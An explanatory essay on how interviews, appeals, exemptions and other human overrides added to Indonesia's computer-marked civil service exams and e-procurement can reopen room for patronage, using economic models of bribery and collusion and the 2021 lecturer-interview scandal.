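# When human oversight brings back the discretion that automation was meant to remove

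## Why governments automated hiring and purchasing, and where people kept a role

Governments hire and buy on a very large scale, and the officials who decide which applicant gets a permanent post, or which firm builds a road, can ask for money or loyalty in return. Since the early 2000s, a number of governments have moved parts of these decisions onto computers, partly to remove officials' discretion. For hiring, they usually use a computer-marked exam, which candidates take on a computer and software scores. For purchasing, they use e-procurement, which means advertising public contracts, receiving bids and sometimes evaluating them through an online system. Indonesia has adopted both. Registration for its latest civil service recruitment round opened on 27 November 2026, and *Info CPNS 2026* (Akhir, 2026) put the number of posts at 154,052.

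A reform takes a choice away from officials because they abused it. When critics point out that the new system makes mistakes, or cannot judge a candidate's teaching or a builder's equipment, the government adds a safeguard, such as an interview, an appeal or a committee that can reject a bid. Each of these safeguards gives an official a choice again. In hiring and purchasing, it is an open question whether officials sell the new choice as they sold the old one. The same question applies to laws that require people to review the decisions of AI systems.

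Discretion is an official's power to choose among outcomes that the rules leave open. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a 2026 review by Putri and Syahrina, uses the word a little more narrowly, for the practical judgment of frontline officials who turn policy into decisions about particular people. Neither meaning implies wrongdoing. Patronage is giving public jobs or contracts in return for political support, loyalty or money.

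An overseer is a person with authority to check, change, stop or excuse the output of an automated system. An overseer makes an override by replacing the system's result, and grants an exemption by deciding that a case should not come under the automated rule at all. Turning a failed exam into a pass is an override, while letting someone skip the exam is an exemption. The difference matters because an exemption may leave no machine result to compare with the human one. A captured overseer serves the interests of the people or firms under review. Bribes can lead to capture, but so can threats, the hope of a later job, or dependence.

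### What the two reforms replaced

People collected, carried and marked paper exams and typed up the results, and a score could change at any of those steps. *Can we improve the quality of Indonesian public service* (Nuswantoro, 2018) described cheating and nepotism as rampant in Indonesian recruitment before selection went online. Kompas' *Public office is not a commodity* (2019) reported that courts had convicted regional leaders for selling higher posts, but these were promotions within the service, which an entrance exam does not affect. The government's stated purpose in adopting the Computer Assisted Test (CAT) was to reduce fraud, collusion and nepotism in recruitment, according to the proceedings of the *ACCSM+3 International Symposium*, a Southeast Asian meeting on civil service reform.

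KemenPANRB's *Pengadaan Pegawai Aparatur Sipil Negara* (2024), the hiring regulation of Indonesia's ministry for administrative reform, sets out the steps for filling a permanent post. The minister fixes the number of posts, and agencies advertise them for at least fifteen days. Applicants register on a national website, and a committee in each agency checks their documents against the requirements. Those who pass take a basic test of civic knowledge, general intelligence and personal characteristics on the CAT, which the national civil service agency, BKN, operates. The highest scorers above a pass mark, normally up to three for each post, take a second test in the field of the job, also on the CAT. The basic test makes up 40 percent of the final score and the field test 60 percent, and the posts go to the highest-ranked applicants.

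Much of this requires no judgment from a marker. In the 2021 round, a correct answer in the civic and intelligence sections earned five points and a wrong or blank one earned none, according to *PANRB Ministry Issues Decision on Passing Score for Selection Test* (2021) from Setkab, Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat. BKN also showed live scores on YouTube, according to Setkab's *Minister Warns Test Takers of Middlemen* (2021). The 2024 rules require the published result to match the score on the monitor at the test site, which makes it hard to secretly change a score afterwards.

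Purchasing was also open to abuse, often at the point where firms submitted bids in person. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2014) collects accounts from public works in India and Indonesia. Indian contractors reported that people had physically intimidated them or barred them from submitting bids. Others alleged that officials altered bids, looked inside them early or lost them on purpose. In Indonesia, an official could withhold the detailed tender documents from a firm he did not favour, or misinform it about how to submit. An online system addresses these practices fairly directly, because any registered firm can download the documents without having to get past a clerk or a rival's men. The International Growth Centre's *The impact of electronic procurement of public works contracts* adds the aim of breaking up local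 cartels by making tenders known to firms from elsewhere.

In a typical road tender, the agency approves the project and publishes a notice. Firms obtain the documents, then submit evidence of their qualifications and a price. Officials decide which firms qualify, open those firms' prices, and award the contract to the lowest bidder among them. E-procurement moves some or all of the communication between firms and the agency online. Indonesia's first version, which the public works ministry introduced from 2004, was "semi-electronic". Firms registered, downloaded documents and posted complaints online, but a regulation still required them to submit the final bid on paper.

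Neither country changed the rule for choosing the winner when it made this switch. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues, quoted in a Harvard Kennedy School summary of their work, call e-procurement a "partial reform". It changed how firms apply, but officials still selected among the applicants much as before.

### Five points at which people remain

People still write the criteria, score what software cannot score, grant exemptions, review or override results, and administer the software. Two imagined people illustrate these roles. Sari is a graduate applying for a statistician post in an Indonesian ministry. Anton owns a small road-building firm and is bidding for a contract in a district where he knows nobody.

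Before Sari applied, someone decided what requirements she had to meet. The 2024 rules list general conditions, such as an age between 18 and 35, and let the agency's appointing official add others to suit the post. This is sensible because a statistician needs different training from a nurse, but an official who wanted to favour a nephew could ask for a certificate that the nephew already holds. Anton faces the same risk if the tender calls for a machine that only one local firm owns. Software applies such a criterion to everyone in the same way, which makes the tampering hard to see. Pass marks are criteria too. The *ACCSM+3 International Symposium* proceedings recount that in 2018 the government let candidates below the threshold continue if they ranked high enough, and that it adjusted the thresholds in later rounds. Nothing in that account suggests favouritism, but it shows that people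 set the pass mark and can change it.

Scoring is the most familiar of the five roles. Even the computer test involves some human judgment, because its personal characteristics section awards one to five points depending on how appropriate an answer is, and people ranked the answers when they wrote the questions. The extra tests leave more room for judgment. With the minister's approval, a central ministry may add up to three to the field test, such as psychological tests, work trials and interviews. Together these can count for at most half of the field score, and an interview for at most a tenth. Since the field test makes up 60 percent of the total, Sari's interviewers control no more than 6 points in 100. Local governments may add one extra test for highly technical posts, but not an interview.

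Six points can matter if Sari leads her nearest rival by only two. The caps limit only the weight of a test. The same regulation lets agencies designate an extra test as eliminating, which means that a candidate who fails it is out whatever its weight, provided that they announce this and the criteria in advance. Admission to the state service schools, which train future civil servants, depends more on the later tests. Under KemenPANRB's *Penerimaan Peserta Didik Sekolah Kedinasan* (2026), the computer test decides who goes forward, but the final ranking comes from further tests that the ministry or agency running the school designs, subject to the minister's approval. The computer score then only breaks ties.

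In the Indian road programme that Lewis-Faupel and colleagues describe, state engineers first judge from each firm's papers whether it has the training, equipment and experience for the job. If they decide that it does not, they reject the bid without comparing its price, so even the lowest bidder can lose at this stage. This is called technical disqualification. Consulting contracts in Indonesia left even more room for discretion, because the winner depended on a formula that combined price with a technical score.

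Exemptions are often kinder, but they can require someone to judge who qualifies. The 2021 exam gave blind candidates 130 minutes instead of 100 but gave no extra time to those with low vision, so somebody had to decide which candidates counted as blind. BKN's *Sistem Seleksi CASN Tahun Anggaran 2024* (2024) shows results processed against either an ordinary or an affirmative threshold, and the 2024 regulation permits exceptions to the age limit for certain posts. An exemption can also cover a whole recruitment. An agency that runs its own hiring of contract staff for specialist posts may, with the minister's approval, test and interview them outside the CAT. Purchasing had a similar exemption in the Indian states that kept contracts below a certain value on paper. An official there who split one road into several small contracts might keep all of them out of the electronic system.

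Suppose the agency's committee rejects Sari's application because the name of her degree differs by one word from the name on its list. She has three days to object, and the committee may accept her objection if the mistake was not hers. Later in the process, the appointing official must cancel a candidate's pass if the candidate turns out not to meet the requirements, and the national selection committee may annul results if an agency did not follow the guidelines. Similarly, a losing rival might complain about the award to Anton, and an official who upheld the complaint could take the contract away from him.

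The effort needed to override the software depends on its design. Putri and Syahrina use a typology with four degrees of automation. In the first, the software only prepares information for a human decision. In the second, it suggests a decision that a person must approve or override. In the third, its decision takes effect unless a person steps in. In the fourth, no person is involved. An official who wants to block Sari's result can simply withhold approval under the second. Under the third, he has to step in, which may leave a record.

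Finally, people still have to run the automated systems. Under the 2024 rules, the national selection committee, chaired by the head of BKN, prepares the registration site, the CAT and the system that processes the scores. Its teams include one that writes questions, one for technology security and one for technology audit, so the people who coordinate checks on the system sit on the same committee as the people who prepare it. If an administrator leaked questions to Sari's rival, the live scoreboard would not expose it, because it would show the score the rival actually got. An administrator who could read sealed bids early could tell a favoured firm what price would beat Anton's. Putri and Syahrina describe this general pattern as discretion moving "upstream", from the official at the desk to the people who design the system and set its variables and limits.

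### Three positions on human oversight

Some people argue that oversight lets favouritism back in. If the exam works because nobody can influence it, then people who want to buy a result will target any human steps added to it. Officials have defended the CAT as safe from such influence. A ministry spokesman told reporters that it was "impossible for mafia to penetrate the system", according to Tempo's *Ministry Guarantees Clean CPNS Recruitment* (2017), but that assurance covers only the steps that software controls. Times Higher Education's *Corruption in higher education is holding Indonesia back* argues that interviews and teaching tests run entirely by universities leave lecturer selection open to nepotism. Another worry is that a corrupt interview may be worse alongside a clean exam than on its own, because the exam makes the outcome look fair.

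The opposing argument is that rules cannot foresee every case, so someone needs the authority to correct errors. Sari's degree title is a mild example of what goes wrong when nobody has it. Some things that matter are also hard to score automatically, such as whether a lecturer can teach or whether Anton's firm really has the machines it lists. A government that awarded every road contract to the lowest bidder without checking would sometimes get no road. Defenders of oversight can add that removing the official at the desk leaves the discretion of designers and administrators in place, and that someone should be able to challenge them. These points seem right as far as they go, but an overseer who can correct errors can also introduce them, and these points give little basis for predicting which will happen.

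A third view is that the effect of oversight depends on who controls the overseer. Under the 2024 hiring rules, when an applicant objects to the document check, the agency committee that made the check also rules on the objection. The agency's own appointing official set up that committee. When an applicant objects to the final result, the committee needs approval from the head of the national selection committee before it changes anything. On this view, the second kind of appeal is safer because a local patron would also have to influence someone outside his own agency.

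The same concern arose in a dispute that VOI (2024), an Indonesian news site, covered in May of that year. The head of the national Ombudsman wanted that year's selection postponed until after the November regional elections, to keep politicians from using it as a political commodity. The head of the civil service commission answered that the CAT greatly narrowed the room for this, and contrasted it with the hiring of temporary "honorary" staff to serve local candidates' electoral interests. His defense of the test did not address the Ombudsman's worry about the people around it and what they stood to gain that year. The third position moves the problem up a level. Somebody appoints the head of the national committee too, and a reformer who relies on a distant overseer has to explain why that person would be harder to bribe or intimidate than the official at the counter was.

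## When the power to override a decision is worth buying

Economists have studied a version of this question since the 1970s, mostly in relation to police officers and inspectors. They treat a corrupt decision as a gamble and compare what an official could gain with what he could lose. This is a narrow view of why people behave honestly, but it helps explain why officials might sell overrides in one office but not in another.

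### Pay and detection

The starting point for most of this work is Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, his slides for a course at MIT, sets out their model in a few lines. An official earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. If he takes a bribe b, there is a probability p that someone detects it, and he then loses both the job and the bribe and earns v. Otherwise he keeps the wage and the bribe. He is indifferent between honesty and corruption when

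w = pv + (1 − p)(b + w), which rearranges to w − v = b(1 − p)/p.

The left-hand side of the second equation is the premium the job pays over the alternative, and the government has to pay at least this much to keep him honest. For a bribe of 10,000, in any currency, the premium is 10,000 if the chance of detection is 50 percent. It rises to 40,000 at 20 percent and to 190,000 at 5 percent. A government can therefore audit less if it pays more, but this becomes very expensive once detection is rare.

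Becker and Stigler suggested that the government could recover the premium by selling the job for the same amount. The official would then earn no more than the market rate overall, but would still have a lot to lose by being fired. Olken objects that a state that collects large entry fees has an incentive to fire people without cause. A well-paid post is also a more valuable gift for a politician to hand out, so a premium meant to prevent bribery could encourage patronage.

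The chance of detection may depend on how many colleagues are corrupt, since honest ones are more likely to report a bribe. Olken illustrates this by setting the chance of detection equal to the share of officials who are honest. With a premium of 40,000 and a bribe of 10,000, an official would sell only if more than 80 percent of his colleagues did. Two offices with identical pay and rules could then end up with almost everyone honest in one and almost everyone corrupt in the other, and a temporary crackdown might clean up the corrupt office permanently.

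### The condition for a corrupt deal

Becker and Stigler's equation treats the bribe as given, but what someone will pay depends on what the override is worth to them. Suppose one of Anton's rivals wants the engineer who checks bidders' qualifications to reject Anton's bid. Let V be the rival's gain if the bid is rejected. Let W be the total premium over the rest of the engineer's career, which he would lose along with his job if caught. Let F be the engineer's fine, G the rival's fine, and p the chance that investigators detect and punish the deal.

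The engineer will accept a bribe b only if it exceeds his expected loss, p(W + F). The rival will pay only if b is less than V − pG, his gain minus his expected fine. A bribe that suits both of them exists only if p(W + F) is less than V − pG, or equivalently if

p(W + F + G) < V.

The bribe drops out of the condition because it only moves money from one party to the other. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, derived a condition of the same form for an offender who bribes an enforcement agent not to report him. They left out the loss of the job but included a reward for reporting, which makes the agent more expensive to bribe.

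Suppose V is 10,000, W is 40,000, F is 20,000 and G is zero. The engineer has 60,000 to lose, so deals stop when p reaches 10,000/60,000, or about 17 percent. If p is 10 percent, he needs at least 6,000 and the rival will pay up to 10,000, which leaves 4,000 to bargain over. If p is 20 percent, he needs 12,000 and there is no deal.

These results are quite sensitive to the inputs. An engineer close to retirement might have only 10,000 of job value left, and p would then have to reach 33 percent. If the government cancels a corrupt award whenever it detects one, the rival collects V only when the deal stays hidden, and the threshold falls from 17 to about 14 percent. If the contract is worth 100,000 to the rival, even certain detection is not enough, because the gain exceeds everything the two of them could lose.

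Raising the fines is a limited remedy, because an overseer cannot pay more than he owns and a penalty can change behavior in unintended ways. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) studies an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution, and finds that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution. An inspector who hopes for bribes has a reason to look for violations, and he may look less hard once bribes become too risky. The paper still concludes that society should wipe out corruption, because bribery is an inefficient way to motivate an inspector.

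Fining the payer raises a similar problem. In the formula, a fine on the payer deters as well as a fine on the overseer, but in practice a payer who faces a fine is less likely to come forward, which lowers p, the chance of detection. With the numbers above, a payer's fine of 20,000 lowers the threshold from 17 to 12.5 percent. But if the fine also discourages enough payers from coming forward to cut the chance of detection from 18 to 12 percent, a deal that was impossible before becomes possible.

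### How the parties hide a deal and enforce it

Even when a bribe would benefit both sides, neither can enforce the deal in court. Polinsky and Shavell point out that an enforcement agent could take the money and then ask for more, while the payer could threaten to expose the agent unless he gives some of it back. They therefore need some other reason to trust each other.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) explains where this trust might come from and how it can harm an organization. In its example, an engineer samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the owner. If the engineer and worker cannot trade favors, the owner can pay the engineer a flat salary, which gives him no reason to lie. If they can trade favors out of the owner's sight, any penalty for faulty pieces gives the worker a reason to offer the engineer favors for a clean report. When the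 owner has no other evidence about quality, the reports become worthless and there is no point in hiring the engineer.

Tirole notes that this extreme result does not always hold, because an owner who can observe some outcome related to quality can tie the engineer's pay to it. This is easier when officials oversee an automated system, because the government can keep the original exam score or ranking of bids and tie the overseer's pay or penalties to it, unless the case was exempt.

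Favors also tend not to be money, because money leaves evidence. Tirole's examples include defense contractors who give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. Everyone can see the job, but the contractor can say he hired the person for his talent. Tirole adds that a worker knows what his supervisor saw and can tell whether the supervisor has kept his side of a bargain. The owner usually cannot, so supervisors can more easily build trust with the people they check than with the people they report to. Such bargains become easier to enforce the longer the relationship lasts, which may be why some organizations rotate supervisors or hire outside consultants.

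An overseer can sell a promise not to look, as well as a false report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor at all. This may be harder to prove than a false report, since a supervisor who never looked has not written anything untrue.

Tirole used collusion to explain why large organizations rely on impersonal rules. A foreman may have no authority to excuse a worker's absence, even if only he knows that the worker has a good reason. With that authority, he could excuse absences in return for favors. The drawback, as Tirole observes, is that clerks often admit that a rule ought not to apply to a case but apply it anyway. Marking exams by computer is a rule of this kind and has the same drawback.

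### Collusion, extortion and threats

The deal between Anton's rival and the engineer is collusion, an agreement between an overseer and someone he oversees to misreport or decide wrongly for shared gain. Extortion is an overseer's demand for payment to leave a correct decision alone. For example, if Anton has submitted the best bid and the engineer asks him for money not to disqualify it, Anton would be paying for something he was already entitled to. The distinction matters for detection because a victim of extortion, unlike a partner in collusion, has a reason to complain.

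*Corruption* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) draws a related distinction between corruption without theft and corruption with theft. Suppose the government charges 100 for an import license. Without theft, the official who sells it passes the 100 on to the treasury and charges extra for himself, so the importer pays more than 100. With theft, the official hides the sale and keeps whatever the importer pays, which might be only 60. The importer then prefers the corrupt official to an honest one, and so do competitors who want the same discount. Shleifer and Vishny expected corruption with theft to spread and persist for this reason.

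An override can be corrupt in two ways. If an agency wrongly rejects Sari's application and the committee asks her for money to correct the mistake, she pays for a result she was owed and has good reason to be angry. If another applicant pays the committee to accept a false degree, they both gain, and whoever loses out may never know. A government that relies on complaints will therefore tend to hear about the first kind of case and miss the second, which probably does more damage.

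Polinsky and Shavell give an example of how bribery and extortion together weaken enforcement. Offenders face an 11 percent chance of detection and a fine of 10,000, so breaking the law has an expected cost of 1,100. If agents can take bribes, a detected offender pays a bribe of 7,000 instead, and the expected cost falls to 770. If agents can also threaten to frame innocent people, someone who obeys the law still has a 3.3 percent chance of paying 7,000, or 231 on average. Breaking the law then adds only 539 to a person's expected cost, less than half the original 1,100.

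They also concluded that the state should not punish extortion. In their model, punishing it either fails to stop it and adds to the burden on victims, who risk a fine for paying, or leads agents to frame people instead of threatening them, which is worse. They accept that this could change under other assumptions. Their finding that extortion requires a credible threat may be more useful for designing oversight. An agent rewarded for each violation he reports has a reason to carry out a threat to frame someone. An engineer on a flat salary gains nothing by wrongly disqualifying Anton, so Anton could refuse to pay. But if a rival would pay for the disqualification, the threat becomes credible, so the chance to collude with one bidder makes it easier to extort money from another.

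Pressure can also come from outside. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that combine bribes with threats. The title means "silver or lead", the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave to judges. An official in the model accepts a bribe if the bribe plus the harm he avoids is at least as large as what he loses by acting corruptly, so a threat lets the group offer a smaller bribe. Making threats can also take few resources, because the group has to carry them out only against officials who refuse.

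In the example of Anton's rival, if the engineer expects to suffer harm worth T for refusing, the condition for a deal becomes p(W + F + G) < V + T, leaving aside what the threat costs the rival. If T is 5,000, the chance of detection needed to stop the deal rises from 17 to 25 percent. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the smallest bribe the engineer would accept falls from 6,000 to 1,000. If T is more than 50,000, even certain detection would not stop the deal.

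Violence is the most obvious kind of threat. Dal Bó and colleagues describe a 2002 campaign in which the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. The model also covers lawsuits and smear campaigns, which people can also use in much safer countries. All of these threats make the job less attractive, so able people stay away even if recruitment works perfectly.

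Legal immunity for officials can therefore reduce corruption, because it protects honest officials from false accusations even though it also shelters corrupt ones from prosecution. Dal Bó and colleagues found that immunity reduces capture where courts are ineffective and increases it where courts work well.

### What a second approver changes

Suppose two engineers must sign before anyone can disqualify Anton. If each has 60,000 to lose, and investigators who uncover the deal punish both, the condition becomes p(2W + 2F + G) < V. The threshold falls to 10,000/120,000, or about 8 percent, half of what it was. With detection at 10 percent, each engineer needs 6,000, so the rival would have to pay 12,000 for a disqualification worth 10,000 to him.

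A second approver may also be someone who would refuse any offer. If 70 percent of engineers would take a bribe under the right conditions, the chance that two unrelated engineers both would is 49 percent. If the same patron picked both of them for their loyalty, the chance may be close to 70 percent.

The threshold halves only if the two engineers act independently. Collusion could weaken this protection in two ways, even though the engineers still have two jobs between them. The junior engineer may sign whatever his superior puts in front of him. The rival then pays only the superior, and because the junior can later say that he trusted the file, only one job is really at risk and the threshold returns to 17 percent. Alternatively, the two may cover for each other, which leaves the threshold at 8 percent but lowers the actual chance of detection. If that chance drops from 10 to 5 percent,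 each engineer needs only 3,000 and the rival can afford them both.

Extra approvers can also make extortion worse. If either engineer can block Anton's bid alone, each can demand a payment. Shleifer and Vishny compared this to separate monopolists selling goods that a buyer needs together. Each seller raises his price without caring that the other loses customers as a result. Their example was Russia in the early 1990s, where a foreign investor had to bribe every agency with a say in the investment.

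Suppose that firms value a permit at anything from 0 to 12,000, spread evenly, and that an official must ask every firm for the same bribe. A single official collects the most by asking for 6,000, which half of the firms will pay. Two officials who set their demands separately will each ask for 4,000, so the total rises to 8,000 and only a third of the firms go ahead. If the two colluded, they would bring the total back down to 6,000. Collusion therefore helps a firm facing extortion, but it hurts an honest firm whose competitor is bribing the officials for a corrupt deal.

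The two effects need not occur together. A government could require two signatures to change a computer's result and none to let it stand. A corrupt buyer would then have to pay two people, while someone who already had a favorable result would not need a signature. This would not protect Sari, whose result is wrong and needs correcting, because the two approvers could each ask her for money before signing.

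### When overrides do more harm than good

The power to override an automated system may be worth having even if some overrides are sold, because honest overseers correct mistakes. Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, the overseer corrects 30 of these errors, and each sold override does twice as much harm as a correction does good. Measured in corrections, the net value of the power to override is 30 − 2s, where s is the number of overrides sold. If more than 15 are sold, the government would do better to leave all 50 errors alone.

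Fifteen sold overrides are only 1.5 percent of all cases. At that point the overseer has made 45 overrides, and two-thirds of them are genuine corrections. The safeguard is no longer worth having, but a reviewer who looked at a handful of the overrides could easily get a good impression of it.

The assumption that a sold override does twice as much harm as a correction does good is only illustrative. There is reason to think the harm is often larger than the benefit, since the people who need to buy a result tend to be those who could not get it on merit, and a bad appointment can last for decades. The break-even point would be 30 if the harm and the benefit were equal, and 6 if the harm were five times as large. Honest mistakes also lower the break-even point. If an overseer mistakenly changes ten correct results, and each change does one unit of harm, it falls from 15 to 10.

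When the machine is more accurate, it takes fewer sold overrides to cancel out the benefit of oversight. If the system made 20 errors instead of 50, and the overseer still caught 60 percent of them, he would make 12 corrections, and 6 sold overrides would cancel them out. Demand for sold overrides would not fall in the same way, because buyers mostly want to overturn correct decisions.

The chance of detection affects this calculation because it determines which overrides are worth buying. If the chance is 10 percent and the overseer has 60,000 to lose, only overrides worth more than 6,000 to someone are at risk. At 15 percent, the threshold rises to 9,000. If 20 of the 1,000 people would pay more than 6,000 for an override but only 10 would pay more than 9,000, this modest improvement in detection is enough to make a harmful safeguard useful. It may also be possible to keep the override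 for small matters, where nobody would pay much for it, and withhold it where the stakes are high.

These totals leave out payments that do not change a result. Extortion may cost firms a lot of money even when every decision is correct. An overseer could also charge for his 30 corrections. The record would then look perfect, but the machine's mistakes would go uncorrected for people who could not pay.

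### What the arithmetic leaves out

An official who helps a cousin or a member of his own party benefits from the decision itself, and this benefit can be added to V. It lowers the bribe he would need, sometimes to zero, in which case there is no payment to trace.

Party pressure is a bigger problem for the model. So far, the overseer has risked his job only by selling an override, but if a patron controls his appointment, he may also lose it by refusing one. Let q be the chance that he loses his job for refusing. The condition for a deal becomes p(W + F + G) < V + qW. With the earlier numbers and q at 50 percent, the chance of detection needed to stop the deal rises from 17 to 50 percent. Higher pay therefore protects an overseer only if he is more likely to lose his job for selling a decision than for refusing to, and it makes him more willing to go along if q is greater than p.

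Hopes of a future job work much like bribes, but they are harder to measure. An overseer may go easy on a firm that might hire him in five years, even if the firm promises nothing and he doesn't think of it as a trade. A fine for bribery would rarely apply to him.

Finally, nobody in these offices knows p. An overseer acts on what he believes about detection, and a buyer who can choose among overseers will look for the one least worried about it. Detection may also fail to lead to punishment. When Olken raised the chance of a government audit of Indonesian village road projects from 4 percent to certainty, an estimated 19 percent of the funds still went missing. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but most were procedural breaches, such as missing receipts, that did not prove theft.

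## Interviews beside computer-marked civil service exams

The best evidence that computer marking reduces cheating comes from Indonesian schools rather than the civil service. In *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations*, Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) studied the national exams that students take at the end of grade 9. The results largely decide which senior secondary school a student gets into, and district governments treat high scores as a matter of prestige. According to press reports and anecdotes, students copied from each other or bought answer keys, and teachers corrected answer sheets before sending them off for marking.

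In 2015 the education ministry began giving each school an "integrity index" from 0 to 100. The index falls when many students give identical answers, or when they get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. A third of schools scored below 70, which the ministry regarded as sufficient evidence of cheating. It shared the results with district governments but punished nobody, and most schools' scores barely changed the following year.

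The ministry introduced the computer exam in the same year. Each student gets a different selection from a bank of 30,000 questions per subject, so an answer key or a neighbor's screen is of little use. The software marks the answers and sends them encrypted to a central server, so teachers have nothing to correct. The ministry had earlier raised the number of different paper booklets in each exam room from two to 20, but cheating remained widespread.

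Schools switched at different times, starting with 40 in 2015 and reaching 78 percent of junior secondary schools by 2019. Berkhout and colleagues compared the change in scores at schools that switched in 2017, 2018 or 2019 with the change at schools that still used paper in 2019. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a harder exam. It assumes that the two groups' scores would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they mostly had before the switch.

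Average scores fell by 6.3 points out of 100 in the first year, or half a standard deviation. Some of the drop may have occurred because students were not used to computers, so Berkhout and colleagues looked separately at schools that already had a computer lab. Among those that switched in 2017, scores fell by 12.3 points at schools with a suspicious integrity index and by 6.8 points at the others. For 2019 the figures were 6.8 and 2.1. Overall, they estimate that cheating explains about four times as much of the drop as the lack of computers.

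Cheating had also distorted comparisons between districts. Schools in the richest fifth of districts scored only half a point higher than those in the poorest fifth on paper exams, but 6.2 points higher on computer exams.

Cheating also fell in schools that stayed on paper. When the share of schools using computers in a district rose by 10 percentage points, the integrity index of the remaining paper schools rose by about one point. Teachers from other schools supervise these exams, and a teacher whose own students can no longer cheat has less reason to ignore cheating. Answer keys may also have become harder to find. This fits Olken's example in which honest behavior becomes more attractive as more colleagues are honest, although the data cannot separate the possible causes.

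*From Cheating to Learning* (Berkhout, 2020), an earlier version of the research, reported that scores rebounded within two years, which suggested that students had started to study instead of cheating. In the 2024 version, this recovery disappears after a correction for the decline in cheating at the comparison schools. The computer exam therefore seems to have reduced cheating without improving learning, at least over the three years of data. The government abolished the national exams in 2020, so nobody can follow the effect for longer.

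### What the civil service test changed

Computers also mark Indonesia's civil service test, the CAT, but the evidence about its effect on patronage is much weaker. For *Contextual Bureaucratic Reform in the Recruitment System of the State Civil Apparatus*, Simandjorang and Kurniawan (2022) interviewed officials from the agencies that run recruitment, the Ombudsman, local governments and groups representing applicants. The secretary of Serang Regency told them that local officials had become mere "onlookers" and that even a president's child could not go on to the next stage after failing the basic test.

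This is good evidence that local officials lost a way of influencing recruitment. It doesn't show how many jobs went to relatives or supporters before, or how many still do. The civil service commission chairman's defense of the CAT in VOI included no measurement either. A convincing study would compare the family and party ties of people hired before and after the CAT arrived in 2013, ideally across agencies that adopted it at different times. The exam is also vulnerable to cheating. BKN (2022) reported that 359 candidates were disqualified in an investigation of cheating in the 2021 round.

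More competent recruits may not mean less patronage. In *Democratization and the State*, Pierskalla (2022) used data on promotions in Indonesia's civil service before and after the country became democratic in 1999. Elections increased educated civil servants' advantage in promotion, but promotions also began to follow the electoral calendar, and public services improved little. Pierskalla argues that politicians need competent people to hand out favors on a large scale, and can use the timing of promotions to keep them obedient. Because he studied promotion rather than entry, his findings are at most a warning about how much a better entrance exam can achieve.

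Central ministries kept the interview alongside the computer-assisted test (CAT), and Simandjorang and Kurniawan note that the interviewers there need no certification. They also found that control of the field stage, when the interviews take place, was still inadequate, especially on transparency. State universities recruit permanent lecturers through a central ministry, and the interview in that process caused a public scandal.

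### The 2021 lecturer appointments

A lecturer at an Indonesian state university may be a civil servant or an employee of the university. The duties are the same, but the civil servant often earns more and can expect a pension. Universities therefore have a reason to help their existing staff win civil service posts, even when nobody pays a bribe. The posts are also open to outsiders, and in the 2021 round all applicants had to pass the same centrally marked tests before the teaching test and interview.

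This account comes from an opinion article in Times Higher Education by Fistra Janrio Tandirerung, an Indonesian master's student in London. After the results came out in December 2021, a rejected candidate wrote online that he had beaten a rival, whom he called Santa, by a wide margin in almost all the tests. But in the teaching test and interview, which the hiring university conducted, he received extremely low marks and Santa very high ones. Santa ended up with the higher total and got the job.

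Santa turned out to be a 34-year-old who already taught at that university without civil service status. Applicants had to be under 35, so this may have been one of Santa's last chances. According to Tandirerung, the university's assessors gave very high marks to all six of its own candidates and extremely low marks, unrelated to test scores, to every outsider. He adds that similar patterns are easy to find in the published scores of many other universities. An acquaintance of his, at a university in Sulawesi, was told to stop his teaching presentation before he had finished the introduction, and then failed because of his low mark for it.

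Chance does not plausibly explain the pattern at Santa's university. If there were twelve outsiders, and the assessors' marks had nothing to do with where a candidate worked, the six insiders would take the top six places only once in 18,564 cases. A legitimate explanation is harder to rule out. The insiders had classroom experience, and their colleagues may have known that they taught well. This could explain their high marks, but it does not explain well why every outsider did extremely badly, including those with strong test scores. Still, the case rests on a rejected candidate's account and one commentator's reading of the scores, and neither proves what the assessors intended.

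The ministry set some of the rules for the universities. Universitas Lambung Mangkurat's *Pengumuman Internal SKB Wawancara dan Microteaching* (2021), a notice to candidates at one state university, refers them to the ministry's announcement for the list of participants, the procedure and the rules of conduct. However, a procedure can set an interview's length and content without ensuring that interviewers mark honestly.

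The scandal came to light because the education ministry published the scores. Its announcement of the final results, *Pengumuman Kelulusan Akhir* (Kemendikbudristek, 2021), came with a detailed breakdown of how each total had been reached. The rejected candidate could compare his interview marks with his exam marks, so in this case the exam did not make the interview look fair. If the university had selected its lecturers by interview alone, he would have had only his own impression that he deserved better.

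Publishing the scores gave candidates evidence but not necessarily a remedy. Kemendikbudristek's *Frequently Asked Question (FAQ) Seleksi Penerimaan CPNS* (2023), which covers the 2021 round, confirms that an objection could change a final result if the national selection committee approved. This works well when someone has misread a diploma, because the reviewer can check it again. A low mark for teaching is much harder to review unless there is a recording of the lesson.

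The Ombudsman received 375 complaints about the 2021 civil service selection, according to IndonesiaSatu's *Ombudsman RI Terima 375 Aduan Masyarakat Terkait Seleksi CASN 2021* (2022), and 255 of them alleged departures from procedure. It blamed poorly qualified local committees and a lack of oversight. The complaints covered the selection for all posts, not only lecturers, so they show that supervision was weak in general but don't establish how many universities rigged their interviews.

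### How a small share of the marks can decide the result

A component's influence on the result depends on how much candidates' scores on it differ, as well as on its official weight. So candidates who did very well in the tests could still lose on an interview and a short lesson.

Suppose an exam counts for 70 percent of the total and an interview for 30 percent. Sari scores 80 on the exam and her rival scores 75, but the interviewers give Sari 40 and her rival 95. Sari's five-point lead on the exam is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points, while her rival's 55-point lead in the interview is worth 0.3 × 55 = 16.5 points, so the rival wins by 81 to 68. Any interview lead of more than 11.7 points would have been enough for the rival to overturn the exam result.

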